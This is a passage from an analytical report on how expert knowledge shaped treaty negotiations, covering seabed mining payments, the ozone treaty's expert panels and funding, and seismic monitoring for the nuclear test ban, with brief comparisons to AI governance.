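In the standard case, a company spent about $560 million before selling any metal. It then spent about $100 million a year on operations and earned $258 million, for a return of 18.14%. The MIT team could show which assumptions mattered most by changing one input at a time.

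| Change from the standard case | Rate of return |
|---|---|
| None | 18.14% |
| Revenue falls by 25% | 9.51% |
| Nickel and copper content of the ore falls from 2.8% to 2% | 11.16% |
| Production starts two years late, after the company has invested | 12.95% |
| Capital costs rise by 25% | 15.01% |
| Operating costs rise by 25% | 15.07% |

Delegates learned from these results about the design of payments as well as their size. An early payment costs a company far more than a late one of the same size. At a discount rate of 18%, a dollar paid at the start of a project costs the company as much as $5.23 paid ten years later. A public authority that is more patient than the company can therefore give up a small early fee in return for a much larger later one, and both sides gain.

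Developing countries had reason to be suspicious of the model, since it came from an American university with support from the US government. But the MIT team had produced more than 75% of the cost estimates independently of the consortia. It had also asked the consortia, banks, other technical schools and government agencies to criticize drafts. Users could change almost all of the roughly 200 inputs, so a delegate who thought the nickel price was too low could enter a higher one and see how the results changed. Quaker and Methodist groups hosted informal seminars where delegates questioned the team.

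The model also gave delegates a way to change position without losing face. James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar who had worked for the US delegation, argued in *The computer as mediator* that a credible outside model lets opponents be "convinced" when they would refuse to concede. He added that such models may be irrelevant when the parties' basic values clash.

The compromise went into the 1982 convention. A company would pay $1 million a year until production began, and could then choose between two schemes. Under one, it would pay 5% of the value of its metals for ten years and 12% after that. Under the other, it would pay a lower charge plus 35% to 70% of its profits, with the share rising as the project recovered its costs and earned higher returns. Both schemes took more money later, when payments would discourage investment less.

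It is hard to say how much of this the model caused, partly because no other conference negotiated the same terms without one. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987) wrote in *The Elements of Negotiation Management* that the model "helped to bring consensus", but Nyhart had led the project. Sebenius's book *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* also gives the model an extensive role, but he too had taken part.

The model was useful because it let the delegates bargain over the terms from a set of guesses they all accepted, not because it was accurate. In a later version, *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture*, Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues (1984) estimated capital costs at about $1.1 billion and the return after inflation at 9.21%, with a range from −6% to 21.96%. They admitted that nobody knew with confidence what such a project would cost.

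The terms never took effect. The Reagan administration reviewed the draft treaty in 1981 and objected to other parts of the mining regime, especially the compulsory sale of private technology. The United States voted against the convention the next year. In 1994, before commercial mining had begun, a new agreement set aside the detailed payment formula. The International Seabed Authority's *DSM* (2017) explains that general principles replaced it, for instance that the system should be fair and that rates should be within the range for mining on land.

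The Authority then had to work out the payments again and went back to MIT. MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) compares payment schemes for the same kind of nodules. This time there were other models too, and a review for the International Seabed Authority (2022) compared four. Critics also questioned what the analysis left out. The International Seabed Authority's *Economic Model of the System of Payments and Stakeholder Feedback* (2020) acknowledged that it did not estimate the cost of damage to ecosystems. Umweltbundesamt (2025), a report from Germany's environment agency, argues that mining should go ahead only if it is first shown to bring a net benefit to humanity. A shared model can make a difficult negotiation manageable, but delegates who rely on it may neglect whatever its builders left out.

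### Sebenius's reply to Haas

Haas argued in a 1992 issue of *International Organization* that experts influence states by changing what leaders believe. Sebenius used negotiation analysis to reply in the same issue. He accepted that shared knowledge matters but thought Haas had paid too little attention to bargaining, since governments that agree about the science still have to divide the gains and costs of acting on it.

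His central concept was the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Experts matter when they change which deals the parties believe are in that zone. They can reveal deals nobody had thought of, such as a charge that starts low and rises. They can also show that a deal one side has been demanding would drive the other away.

The seabed figures show how much a false belief about the zone could cost. Suppose a company would refuse any project that returned less than 15%. Interpolating between the MIT results suggests that a charge of about 10% of revenue, or $26 million a year, would lower the standard return of 18.14% to that limit. If the company persuaded delegates that its return before charges was only 16%, they would think that any charge above about 3%, or $8 million a year, would stop the project. The Authority could then lose up to $18 million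 a year on each mine because nobody on its side could check the claim.

Sebenius also treated experts as participants with their own interests. He described an epistemic community as a natural coalition of believers who want governments to adopt their policy. Like other coalitions, its members recruit allies and try to get around opponents who could block them. His approach is harder to use for prediction, because parties hide the worst deal they would accept, and an analyst who sees only the final treaty can nearly always describe a range of mutually acceptable deals that includes it.

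### What expertise buys

States with fewer experts probably get worse terms when those terms depend on a calculation that only their counterpart can make. None of these studies reliably measures the loss, but they suggest that the number of experts matters less than whether someone on the government's side, or someone both sides trust, can answer the question in dispute. Weiler found no measurable benefit from adding delegates, and one university team provided the numbers for a conference of about 150 states.

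This should encourage small governments negotiating over AI, though the seabed case was easier in one respect. Outsiders knew enough about pumps, ships and metal prices to estimate most of the costs without the companies' help. Outsiders can't estimate a new model's abilities in the same way without access to it.

Expertise helps little when the disagreement is about values or when nobody can enforce the result. It doesn't help at all when the other side has decided to leave for reasons that the experts' work does not address. Better economists in the developing countries' delegations would not have kept the Reagan administration in the seabed regime, because its main objections were not to the payment formula.

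## How did scientists shape the ozone treaty?

The seabed payments never took effect, so they provide little evidence about whether better knowledge leads to a better treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a fuller test. Its parties agreed to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and by November 2026 they had phased out 99.5% of them, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. When the talks began, only a few governments had their own ozone scientists.

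### From a hypothesis to the Vienna Convention

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam because they aren't flammable or toxic. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of them in the air with an instrument he had designed. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), he calculated that nearly all of the CFCs released up to then, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. He assumed they were harmless.

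Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what would happen to them next. In June 1974 they proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

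Most of the people who could test this idea worked in the United States, at universities, at NASA and in the chemical industry. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It and other companies put $3–5 million into academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. Consumers reacted sooner. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, other brands followed, and by the end of the decade American manufacturers had given them up. European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans because their governments rejected the American approach.

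Then the scientific case appeared to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%, but it lowered the estimate to 2–4% in its 1982 and 1983 reports. DuPont stopped funding its search for CFC substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed an eventual ban on CFCs in 1980, but the Reagan administration had little sympathy for the idea.

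International negotiations opened in 1981, during this retreat. According to the timeline in Mitchell's teaching case *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances* (1995), the United States first rejected a control plan from Canada and the Nordic countries, then later joined them in what became known as the Toronto Group. The European Community refused to follow, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its parties to cooperate on research, monitoring and data but did not require any cuts.

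Before 1986, governments also had too many scientific assessments to choose from, and a government with no atmospheric scientists had no good way to decide which to believe. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, lists six from the early 1980s, commissioned separately by NASA, the National Academy of Sciences, the British government, the European Community and two UN bodies. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist, told Grundmann that industry dwelt on the differences between them, so he persuaded researchers from many countries to write a single assessment, which came out in 1986.

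### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting, three British scientists reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. Researchers had expected ozone to thin slowly over many decades, and no one had predicted a loss this large. Scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process had caused it.

A government can have excellent scientists and still ignore them in negotiations, as Britain did. It now had the most important new data in the field and its own experts, including a review group that published its first report on stratospheric ozone in 1987, but the government still opposed strict controls. Britain also had a large CFC producer, ICI, which still supplied the spray-can market that American companies had lost.

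In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran models like those in a recent World Meteorological Organization report. They found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario and concluded that production should stay at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September the company announced its support for international limits.

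The EPA thought a freeze was far too weak. Its officials said that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Suppose the world emitted 100 units of CFCs a year. If a cut to 15 units would hold the total steady, natural processes must have been removing about 15 units a year, so a freeze would have let about 85 units a year keep accumulating.

| Policy | Emitted each year | Removed each year | Added to the atmosphere |
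|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont's freeze | 100 | 15 | 85 |
| 50% cut | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| EPA's 85% cut | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Halving emissions would slow the build-up by about 60% but would not end it. The calculation treats production as equal to emissions, and a delegate could do it by hand. But only people with atmospheric models could supply the figure of 15 units.

In November 1986 the US State Department set out its principles for a treaty. It wanted to limit each country's consumption, which it defined this way:

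consumption = production − exports + imports − amounts destroyed

Under this formula an exported tonne counts against the buyer, so a limit also binds countries that have no CFC factories.

The US government then sent scientists to other capitals to argue for controls, while US environmental groups lobbied in Europe and Japan. The groups were so effective in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. Members of Congress also introduced bills that threatened trade restrictions, and Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, agreed at a hearing that the bills had helped him.

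The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) held a scientific meeting in 1987 to compare what different models predicted for each possible control strategy. Delegates needed the comparison because the predictions depended heavily on assumptions. In one set of projections, damage to public health was 90% greater if emissions grew by 2.5% a year than if they grew by 1.2%.

As late as February 1987, Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, thought a cut of 10–20% over the next decade was the most anyone could achieve. That September, governments agreed to a 50% cut. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community formed the original group and kept tightening the terms for industrial countries.

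| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut in five CFCs by 2000; controls on three halons, used to fight fires |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out of those CFCs by 2000; controls on ten more CFCs and two solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Most CFCs to end by 1996; first binding controls on HCFCs, a CFC substitute |
| Vienna, 1995 | HCFCs to end by 2020, with ten more years of supply for existing equipment |
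| Kigali, 2016 | Gradual cuts in HFCs, a later substitute that spares ozone but warms the climate |

### Haas's explanation

Peter Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) is the best-known account of why governments agreed to the ozone treaty. It draws on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Kenya, and on UNEP and State Department files. Haas credits an epistemic community, his term for experts who share causal beliefs and a policy aim. Its members collected evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies.

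Many of these people were officials themselves, so they did not have to persuade officials. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* gives Haas's list of members, which includes Rowland, Molina and other university scientists, but also the head of the EPA, the executive director of UNEP and Benedick. Most members were American. Haas says their methods ranged from persuading individuals to capturing the channels through which governments made decisions.

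He argues mainly that the community's influence was indirect. By winning over the United States and DuPont, it changed the circumstances in which everyone else had to decide. A European minister might still have doubted the models in 1987 but also had to consider possible American trade restrictions, and a European producer had to worry that DuPont would be first to sell substitutes. They could accept controls for commercial reasons without accepting the science.

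Haas's account explains why the United States led and why countries with little ozone research followed. It fits Britain too, which had the science but fewer members of the epistemic community in senior posts, and which resisted controls for longer. But controls would also have cost British industry more, which could explain some of that resistance. The account is somewhat circular as well, because if the community includes the officials who set American policy, its influence on that policy is unsurprising.

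Luck also played a part. According to Haas, a committee of the past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers drafted the European Community's position. Britain was not on the committee at a crucial time, so the committee could support stronger controls, although Britain could still block them in the full group.

### Profit, substitutes and publicity

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont saw a chance to make money. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that unless governments restricted CFCs everywhere.

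Poor margins explain why DuPont could afford to change sides, but not why it waited until 1986. Its margins had been poor since the late 1970s, yet in 1980 it helped organise an industry alliance against further regulation. By 1986, an ozone hole had been discovered, DuPont's own scientists had produced a worrying forecast, and the company faced a serious threat of strict American rules. Even then, DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten.

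Companies had more influence once the treaty existed. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner calls their advantage "technological power", the ability to steer innovation and bring it to market. Governments never seriously considered setting up their own programmes to research CFC substitutes. They could learn about the atmosphere from NASA, but they had to ask companies how soon refrigerators could work without CFCs.

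In March 1988 a NASA panel published evidence that the protocol might be too weak, and DuPont soon endorsed a complete phase-out. Its managers said they were following the science. Falkner replies that the NASA findings were inconclusive and included no policy recommendation, and that most CFC users did not conclude from them that a complete phase-out was needed. DuPont had less to lose, since CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue.

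HCFCs provide the best evidence for Falkner's argument. These transitional chemicals do less harm to ozone than CFCs, and DuPont and the French company Atochem invested in them heavily. ICI put more of its effort into HFCs, which contain no chlorine. By the early 1990s, most European governments were campaigning to phase out some HCFCs early, while the United States and France defended them. The two sides had nearly swapped the positions they held before Montreal. Their companies' investments can explain this change, but new atmospheric science cannot, since both sides had the same assessments.

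The chemical producers could also be wrong about what was possible. They had warned that CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning circuit boards, would be especially hard to replace, and a government that believed them would have conceded years of unnecessary delay. Within months of the Montreal agreement, the telephone company AT&T and a partner announced a cleaner made from a natural product, and other electronics firms changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

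In *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (1998), Grundmann argues that neither a firm's search for profit nor a consensus of experts can explain the agreement. In a later paper, he points out that scientists still had no commonly accepted explanation of the ozone hole when governments signed. He gives more credit to scientists such as Rowland, who publicly demanded bans when many colleagues considered him an extremist, and to the campaign that spread their views abroad.

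Grundmann explains convincingly why governments acted before they had proof. Haas could answer that the community had to agree only that CFCs threatened ozone, which most of its members believed before anyone had seen the ozone hole. The evidence on publicity is also thin. Grundmann counted eight articles in the *New York Times* and two reports in the German press in the weeks before the Montreal meeting, which is a difference, but both numbers are small. Dialogue Earth cites the official UN history, which records very few news stories about ozone in the years after 1977.

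Karen Litfin's *Ozone discourses* (1994) focuses more on how people presented the science. It describes "knowledge brokers" who put research into a form that policymakers could use. According to a review by the India Environment Portal, she treats knowledge and power as acting on each other, so the way someone frames a finding affects what it can achieve. An obvious example is the word "hole", which Grundmann credits to Rowland. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that a "decreasing trend" would have drawn the same attention. Watson's joint assessment also changed the framing by giving delegates one account of what scientists agreed on, instead of six reports to play against one another. Framing explains less about how fast the phase-out went, because factories needed substitutes that worked.

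### How the treaty supplied expertise

The parties set up three panels that report to all of them, rather than leaving each government to find its own advisers: one on atmospheric science, one on the effects of ozone loss and one on technology and economics. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) explain in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* that the technology panel originally had six committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration and solvents, and a seventh for economics. Each technical committee had one chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. Most of the experts were volunteers. Andersen helped recruit them and lead the panel, so his praise for it is partly praise for his own work.

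The parties invited industry experts onto the technology panel because those experts knew what factories could do. Falkner notes that members had to act as technical experts, not as company representatives, and could only give advice. In 2012, the parties adopted guidelines (Decision XXIV/8) that require members to disclose interests that might bias them. A member with a conflict of interest may have to stay out of the work affected by that conflict.

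These rules can deal with a member who owns shares in a chemical company, but they are less effective against assumptions that a whole industry shares. In 1995 the panel advised that ending HCFC use by 2015 was technically feasible but too expensive, because existing equipment would last beyond that date. The parties chose 2020, and environmental groups complained that industry had got what it wanted.

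However, the panel kept finding that industry could phase out CFCs faster. In 1989 it judged that countries could cut the five main CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. Two years later it thought they could eliminate almost all use between 1995 and 1997. It probably helped that the parties heard from industries with different interests, including electronics, whose engineers had no reason to protect DuPont's sales.

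Developing countries also needed money and staff. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying with the treaty. The three-year budgets listed by the Fund add up to $6.22 billion for 1991 to 2026, though this total may count some carried-over money twice. The first budget was $160 million and the latest is $965 million. Part of the money goes to "institutional strengthening", which supports the national ozone offices that run the treaty in each country. Canan and colleagues count such offices in 146 developing countries, linked by regional networks that let officials learn from their neighbours.

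A meeting in Bangkok in July 2026 showed how small delegations use these arrangements. The technology panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that Cuba, Lesotho and Micronesia questioned the panel directly. They learned that its figures for countries with low consumption mainly covered fixed costs and training, and would leave little for other work such as demonstration projects. The Maldives learned that the training estimate left out certification, licensing and safety standards. These delegations needed someone who knew enough to ask what the estimate included, but they did not need economists who could produce one themselves.

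Asking good questions did not increase the funding. The United States called the panel's scenarios "maximalist", and other donors complained that the Fund had not spent what it already had. In November the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier budgets. That is little more than half of the panel's lowest initial figure.

### States without ozone science in 1987

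The treaty now has 198 parties. Most of them had no say in the atmospheric calculations behind it, but this put them at less of a disadvantage than one might expect, because the scientists who had the knowledge wanted industrial countries to make the first and deepest cuts, which suited the other countries. If American researchers and officials had argued for delay, a country with no models of its own would have struggled to answer them.

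Developing countries still had bargaining power, because they could have undone much of what the others achieved by staying outside the treaty and building their own CFC factories. In 1987 they won a grace period during which they could increase their CFC use, and they then pressed for money and technology until they got the Fund. To do this, they had to understand how much their future consumption mattered to the other side, but they did not need atmospheric chemists.

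Knowledge borrowed from companies served developing countries less well. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22, one of the industry's favourite substitutes, might soon become unacceptable, but industry and Western officials mostly ignored them. Developing countries that switched to HCFCs now have to give them up by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment, and the HFCs that often replace them are also controlled. With better independent advice, a country might have skipped HCFCs.

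Some of these states later helped to write the rules. In 2015 Micronesia proposed that the treaty cover HFCs, and the parties agreed to this at Kigali the next year. Canada, Mexico and the United States had made a similar proposal, so no one can say how much Micronesia's mattered.

Independent measurement is still scarce. Atmospheric readings show more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reported emissions can explain. Finding the source requires monitoring stations, and the Global South has too few. In November 2026 the parties discussed building more but could not agree on the arrangements for host countries. Almost 40 years after Montreal, many governments can question an expert panel's estimates but still rely on other countries' instruments to find out who is breaking the rules.

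## How did states without nuclear weapons gain a say in test ban verification?

In the 1950s, nearly every government that wanted a ban on nuclear tests would have had to rely on other countries' instruments to verify it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did all the testing and held most of the data on how to detect it. When 158 states, including the United States, Russia and Britain, voted for a ban in 1996, scientists from countries without nuclear weapons, especially Sweden and Norway, had already helped design and test its monitoring system.

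### One explosion, three plans

In September 1957 the United States set off RAINIER, a bomb with the force of 1,700 tons of TNT, under the Nevada desert. It was the first underground test to keep all its radioactive products in the ground. Tests in the air or the sea spread debris and sound waves over long distances, but a deep underground test may be detectable only by the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause many times a day.

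From 1 July to 21 August 1958, a Conference of Experts met in Geneva to determine whether a monitoring network could detect nuclear tests. RAINIER was the only underground nuclear explosion for which anyone had data, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). Those data were disputed. The US Atomic Energy Commission had announced that instruments detected the explosion no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording from Alaska, but that recording contained many other signals of about the same size from the same day.

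The conference considered three plans. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. The Americans wanted to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton, which they calculated would take about 650 posts. Britain's William Penney suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides agreed to recommend a network based on Penney's plan. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, and estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American).

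All three plans came from nuclear powers. Canada and France, neither of which had tested a bomb yet, belonged to a joint Western team. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent their own delegations, but the CIA's Herbert Scoville thought they only presented papers that the Soviets had prepared. Scoville also writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that each side's technical arguments closely followed its politics. The Soviets wanted an early ban and made detection sound easy, while Western governments wanted controls first and their delegates stressed the difficulties.

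Good data could still persuade negotiators. The Soviets argued from theory that sound waves would reveal explosions at long range. Three Western scientists then spent a night analysing more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western text with minor changes. A country without a testing programme could not have produced that analysis.

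### The numbers become bargaining positions

In January 1959 the United States reopened the question of verification. Its new HARDTACK II underground tests suggested that 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes as expected would resemble an explosion of a given size. If so, the network agreed in Geneva could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, instead of five or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true number was about zero.

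Part of the error came from the formula for converting a signal's magnitude (m) into the explosion's yield in kilotons (Y). In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that threshold the next month. Later measurements showed how large an explosion the threshold would have allowed.

| Basis for the conversion | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
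|---|---|---|
| American estimate around 1960 | m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada test site, as reported in 1981 | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, as reported in 1992 | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kilotons |

The same seismic threshold would have limited Soviet tests to about a quarter of the yield it allowed the United States, because the rock in Kazakhstan carries seismic signals better, but neither delegation knew this. A cap on training compute would also restrict some parties more than others.

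Albert Latter, an American physicist, then calculated that a bomb in a large enough cavity would send out a signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade one. A US panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely, and tests with conventional explosives also suggested a factor below 300. But a second group of experts, which met in late 1959, could not agree on a joint statement, and its report ended with separate Soviet, British and American annexes.

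The two sides disagreed about how much risk of cheating to accept and how many foreign inspectors to let in, and seismologists could not settle either question. By early 1963 Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year in the Soviet Union, while Khrushchev offered two or three. Eight non-aligned states, which had joined the Geneva talks in 1962, had suggested that an international scientific commission choose which events to inspect, but the Western powers refused. In August 1963 the three nuclear powers signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground and set up no monitoring system. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

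### How a network tells an explosion from an earthquake

A seismometer records how the ground moves. Analysts first work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, then compare arrival times to locate it. The fastest signals, called P-waves, travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air.

Location and depth rule out most seismic events as possible nuclear tests. In one study that Richards and Zavales cite, 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more were either more than 25 km out at sea or over 30 km deep, far below any mine or borehole that could hold a bomb. Analysts could class all of these as earthquakes.

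For the other 10%, they need to look at the waves themselves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes rock in some directions and pulls it in others. The experts of 1958 relied on this difference, but background noise often hides the first movement.

Comparing surface waves with P-waves works much better. Earthquakes produce strong surface waves, which spread across the ground, whereas explosions produce weak ones. In measurements from Nevada, earthquakes had a surface-wave magnitude about 0.8 units higher than explosions with equally strong P-waves. The scale is logarithmic, so the earthquakes' surface waves were about 10^0.8, or six, times larger. The gap was even wider for one explosion in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, whose surface waves had a magnitude of 3.9, when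 an earthquake with the same P-waves would have reached about 6.1.

Seismic waves cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. For that, investigators need radioactive particles or gases that have leaked from the site.

Seismologists worked out the surface-wave method too late for the talks of 1958 to 1963. But Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was already as good as the United States had wanted in 1963. If so, poor seismology cannot explain why a complete ban took another three decades.

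### Sweden proposes a standing group

Sweden had shown early that a country without nuclear weapons could observe tests for itself. A Swedish station recorded the Soviet Union's first underground test, in October 1961, as did six stations in an American network. Sweden's National Defence Research Institute had once worked on a Swedish bomb. From 1972 it was responsible for giving Swedish diplomats the technical information they needed in disarmament talks, according to VERTIC's *Science a force multiplier for disarmament* (2019), and many of its former weapons researchers moved to this work.

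Two of the institute's scientists, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, attended a meeting of experts in Geneva in July 1973. Console (2025) recounts in *The GSE Story* that they left convinced that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. Sweden therefore proposed a permanent group with a political mandate. On 22 July 1976, the Geneva negotiating body, which later became the Conference on Disarmament, set up the Group of Scientific Experts.

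The group had to specify an international monitoring system made up of a network of seismic stations, links for sending the data, and centres to analyse them. Scientists from 21 member states came to at least one of the first four sessions, including experts from India, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru and Mongolia as well as Americans, Soviets and Britons. Six more countries, among them Norway and Australia, took part by invitation, and China had joined by 1986. Sweden's Ulf Ericsson chaired the group until his death in 1982, and Dahlman succeeded him until it finished in 1996. Frode Ringdal of Norway was its scientific secretary for all 20 years.

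The group could work while treaty talks were stalled because taking part did not commit a government to negotiate. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear*, also credits its long mandate, its freedom to choose its own leaders and its official status, which helped governments justify spending on stations. The group met for only four weeks a year, but hundreds of people built and ran equipment in their own countries. Dahlman is judging his own work, though few temporary committees could have kept so many countries building stations for 20 years.

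The group also avoided the questions that had divided the experts in 1959. For political reasons it dealt only with seismic monitoring. As late as August 1991, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the group had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a signal, although this was "of crucial importance" to governments. It did not have to decide how many inspections a treaty should allow, either. When some delegations wanted to tie the group's work to progress on a treaty, others replied that this was outside its technical responsibilities, and a report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) simply recorded both views.

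VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little interest in one. That seems fair, but doing so meant that the scientists spent years improving a system that nobody had agreed to use.

### Three trial runs

By 1978 the group had a basic design with more than 50 stations, an international data exchange and several data centres. It then tested the design in three worldwide trials, GSETT-1, 2 and 3.

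| Trial | Dates | Participants | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSETT-1 | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 37 countries, 75 stations | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| GSETT-2 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 34 countries, 60 stations | The same three and Canberra |
| GSETT-3 | January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 countries, 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | One, near Washington |

In 1984 the stations sent only short lists of measurements, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was. They sent these over the network that weather services use to exchange data, which worked well in many parts of the world. However, a centre that received only measurements could not easily check whether a station's analyst had read the signal correctly.

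The 1991 trial added the recordings themselves. These considerably improved the lists of events, particularly the estimates of depth, which help to rule out earthquakes. The trial also revealed faults that would have been serious in a working system. The centres were supposed to issue their final lists within seven days, but were generally a day or two late and sometimes more than two weeks late. About 20% of the 65,000 reported signals missed the deadline, and more than half could not be matched to any event. Only about 40% of the events on the final lists had been reported by all four centres, although all of them were analysing the same events.

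The stations were also unevenly distributed. About half were in or near Europe, where they picked up large numbers of quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had very few. Several governments lacked the money or equipment to participate fully, and some relied on another country to run their national data centre.

The group responded by replacing the four international centres with one. It also divided the stations into about 50 primary ones, which would send data continuously, and about 100 auxiliary ones, which would send data on request. Having one centre removed the risk that different centres would produce conflicting results, but it was in the United States, so the other countries depended on an American facility for five years. Visiting scientists from many countries helped to run it, which gave those countries some protection.

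The plan for GSETT-3 called for 58 primary stations, and only 43 took part. The group also had to withdraw some auxiliary stations temporarily, according to the Conference on Disarmament. But the trial was running while diplomats wrote the treaty, so they could base the rules on an existing system. The group dropped stations that would not be in the treaty's network and encouraged countries whose stations would be in it to join the trial. The trial's software later moved to the treaty's own data centre in Vienna.

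### Norway's array and American money

Norway was only an observer at the Geneva conference, yet it submitted 12 official papers on monitoring between 1973 and 1992. NORSAR, a seismic research centre outside Oslo, did most of the work behind them.

NORSAR began as an American project. The rock in south-eastern Norway carries signals from Soviet test sites well, so in 1968 the US government agreed to pay for a seismic array there. An array is a set of seismometers whose recordings are combined by computer. The computer shifts each recording slightly in time so that signals from a chosen direction line up, then adds the recordings together, which cancels much of the random noise. NORSAR had 22 clusters of instruments and was about 110 km across. The agreement made its data open to everyone.

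In 1976 the US agency that funded the array changed its priorities and cut it to seven clusters. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, describe how the staff used some of the remaining equipment to try out a much smaller array, only a few kilometres across. They found that this array, called NORESS, could locate a nearby event by itself. The direction came from the way the waves crossed the instruments. The distance came from the delay between the fast P-wave and a slower wave that travels through the Earth's crust:

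distance = delay ÷ (1/slow speed − 1/fast speed)

If two seismic waves from an event travel at roughly 8 and 3.5 km a second and arrive 100 seconds apart, the event was about 620 km away. In an early trial, half of the estimated locations were within 30 km of those from the whole Nordic network, which themselves had an error of 10 to 30 km.

The small array came at a good time, because the three nuclear powers had been discussing monitoring stations on each other's territory, and it suited that purpose. In June 1985 Norway invited the Conference on Disarmament to see the finished array, and 84 people from 41 countries attended. Other countries then built arrays on the same model. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports that a comparison with the official American and Soviet lists after the Cold War showed that NORSAR had recorded every test on them.

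Ringdal and colleagues spent their careers at NORSAR and naturally stress its successes, but they are open about who funded it. The US agency covered all of NORSAR's own costs for NORESS, including about six million kroner a year in the mid-1980s. Norway supplied the site and the staff, and eventually the ideas as well. The Norwegian Foreign Ministry later provided funding but reduced it for many years. When Ringdal and colleagues finished their history in 2021, that funding had only recently returned to its 1999 level, adjusted for inflation.

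### Australia gets round a veto

The nuclear powers still decided when the negotiations would start. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held talks on a complete ban in the late 1970s without the other members of the group, and those talks failed. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the nuclear powers did not agree to let the Conference on Disarmament negotiate a ban until August 1993. Under their mandate, the negotiators had to take the scientists' work into account.

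Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the talks in 1994, tried to finish them before a major conference on nuclear non-proliferation in the spring of 1995. The Acronym Institute, which reported on the negotiations, says the nuclear powers prevented this. China wanted to continue testing, and France wanted to keep the option open until it had elected a new president.

Australia had been part of the technical work from the beginning, sending seismologists to the group and housing one of the four data centres in Canberra in 1991. Early in 1996, Australia and Iran each put forward a complete draft treaty (Johnson, 2009, *Unfinished Business*). The Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, later produced the compromise text that most delegations were ready to accept.

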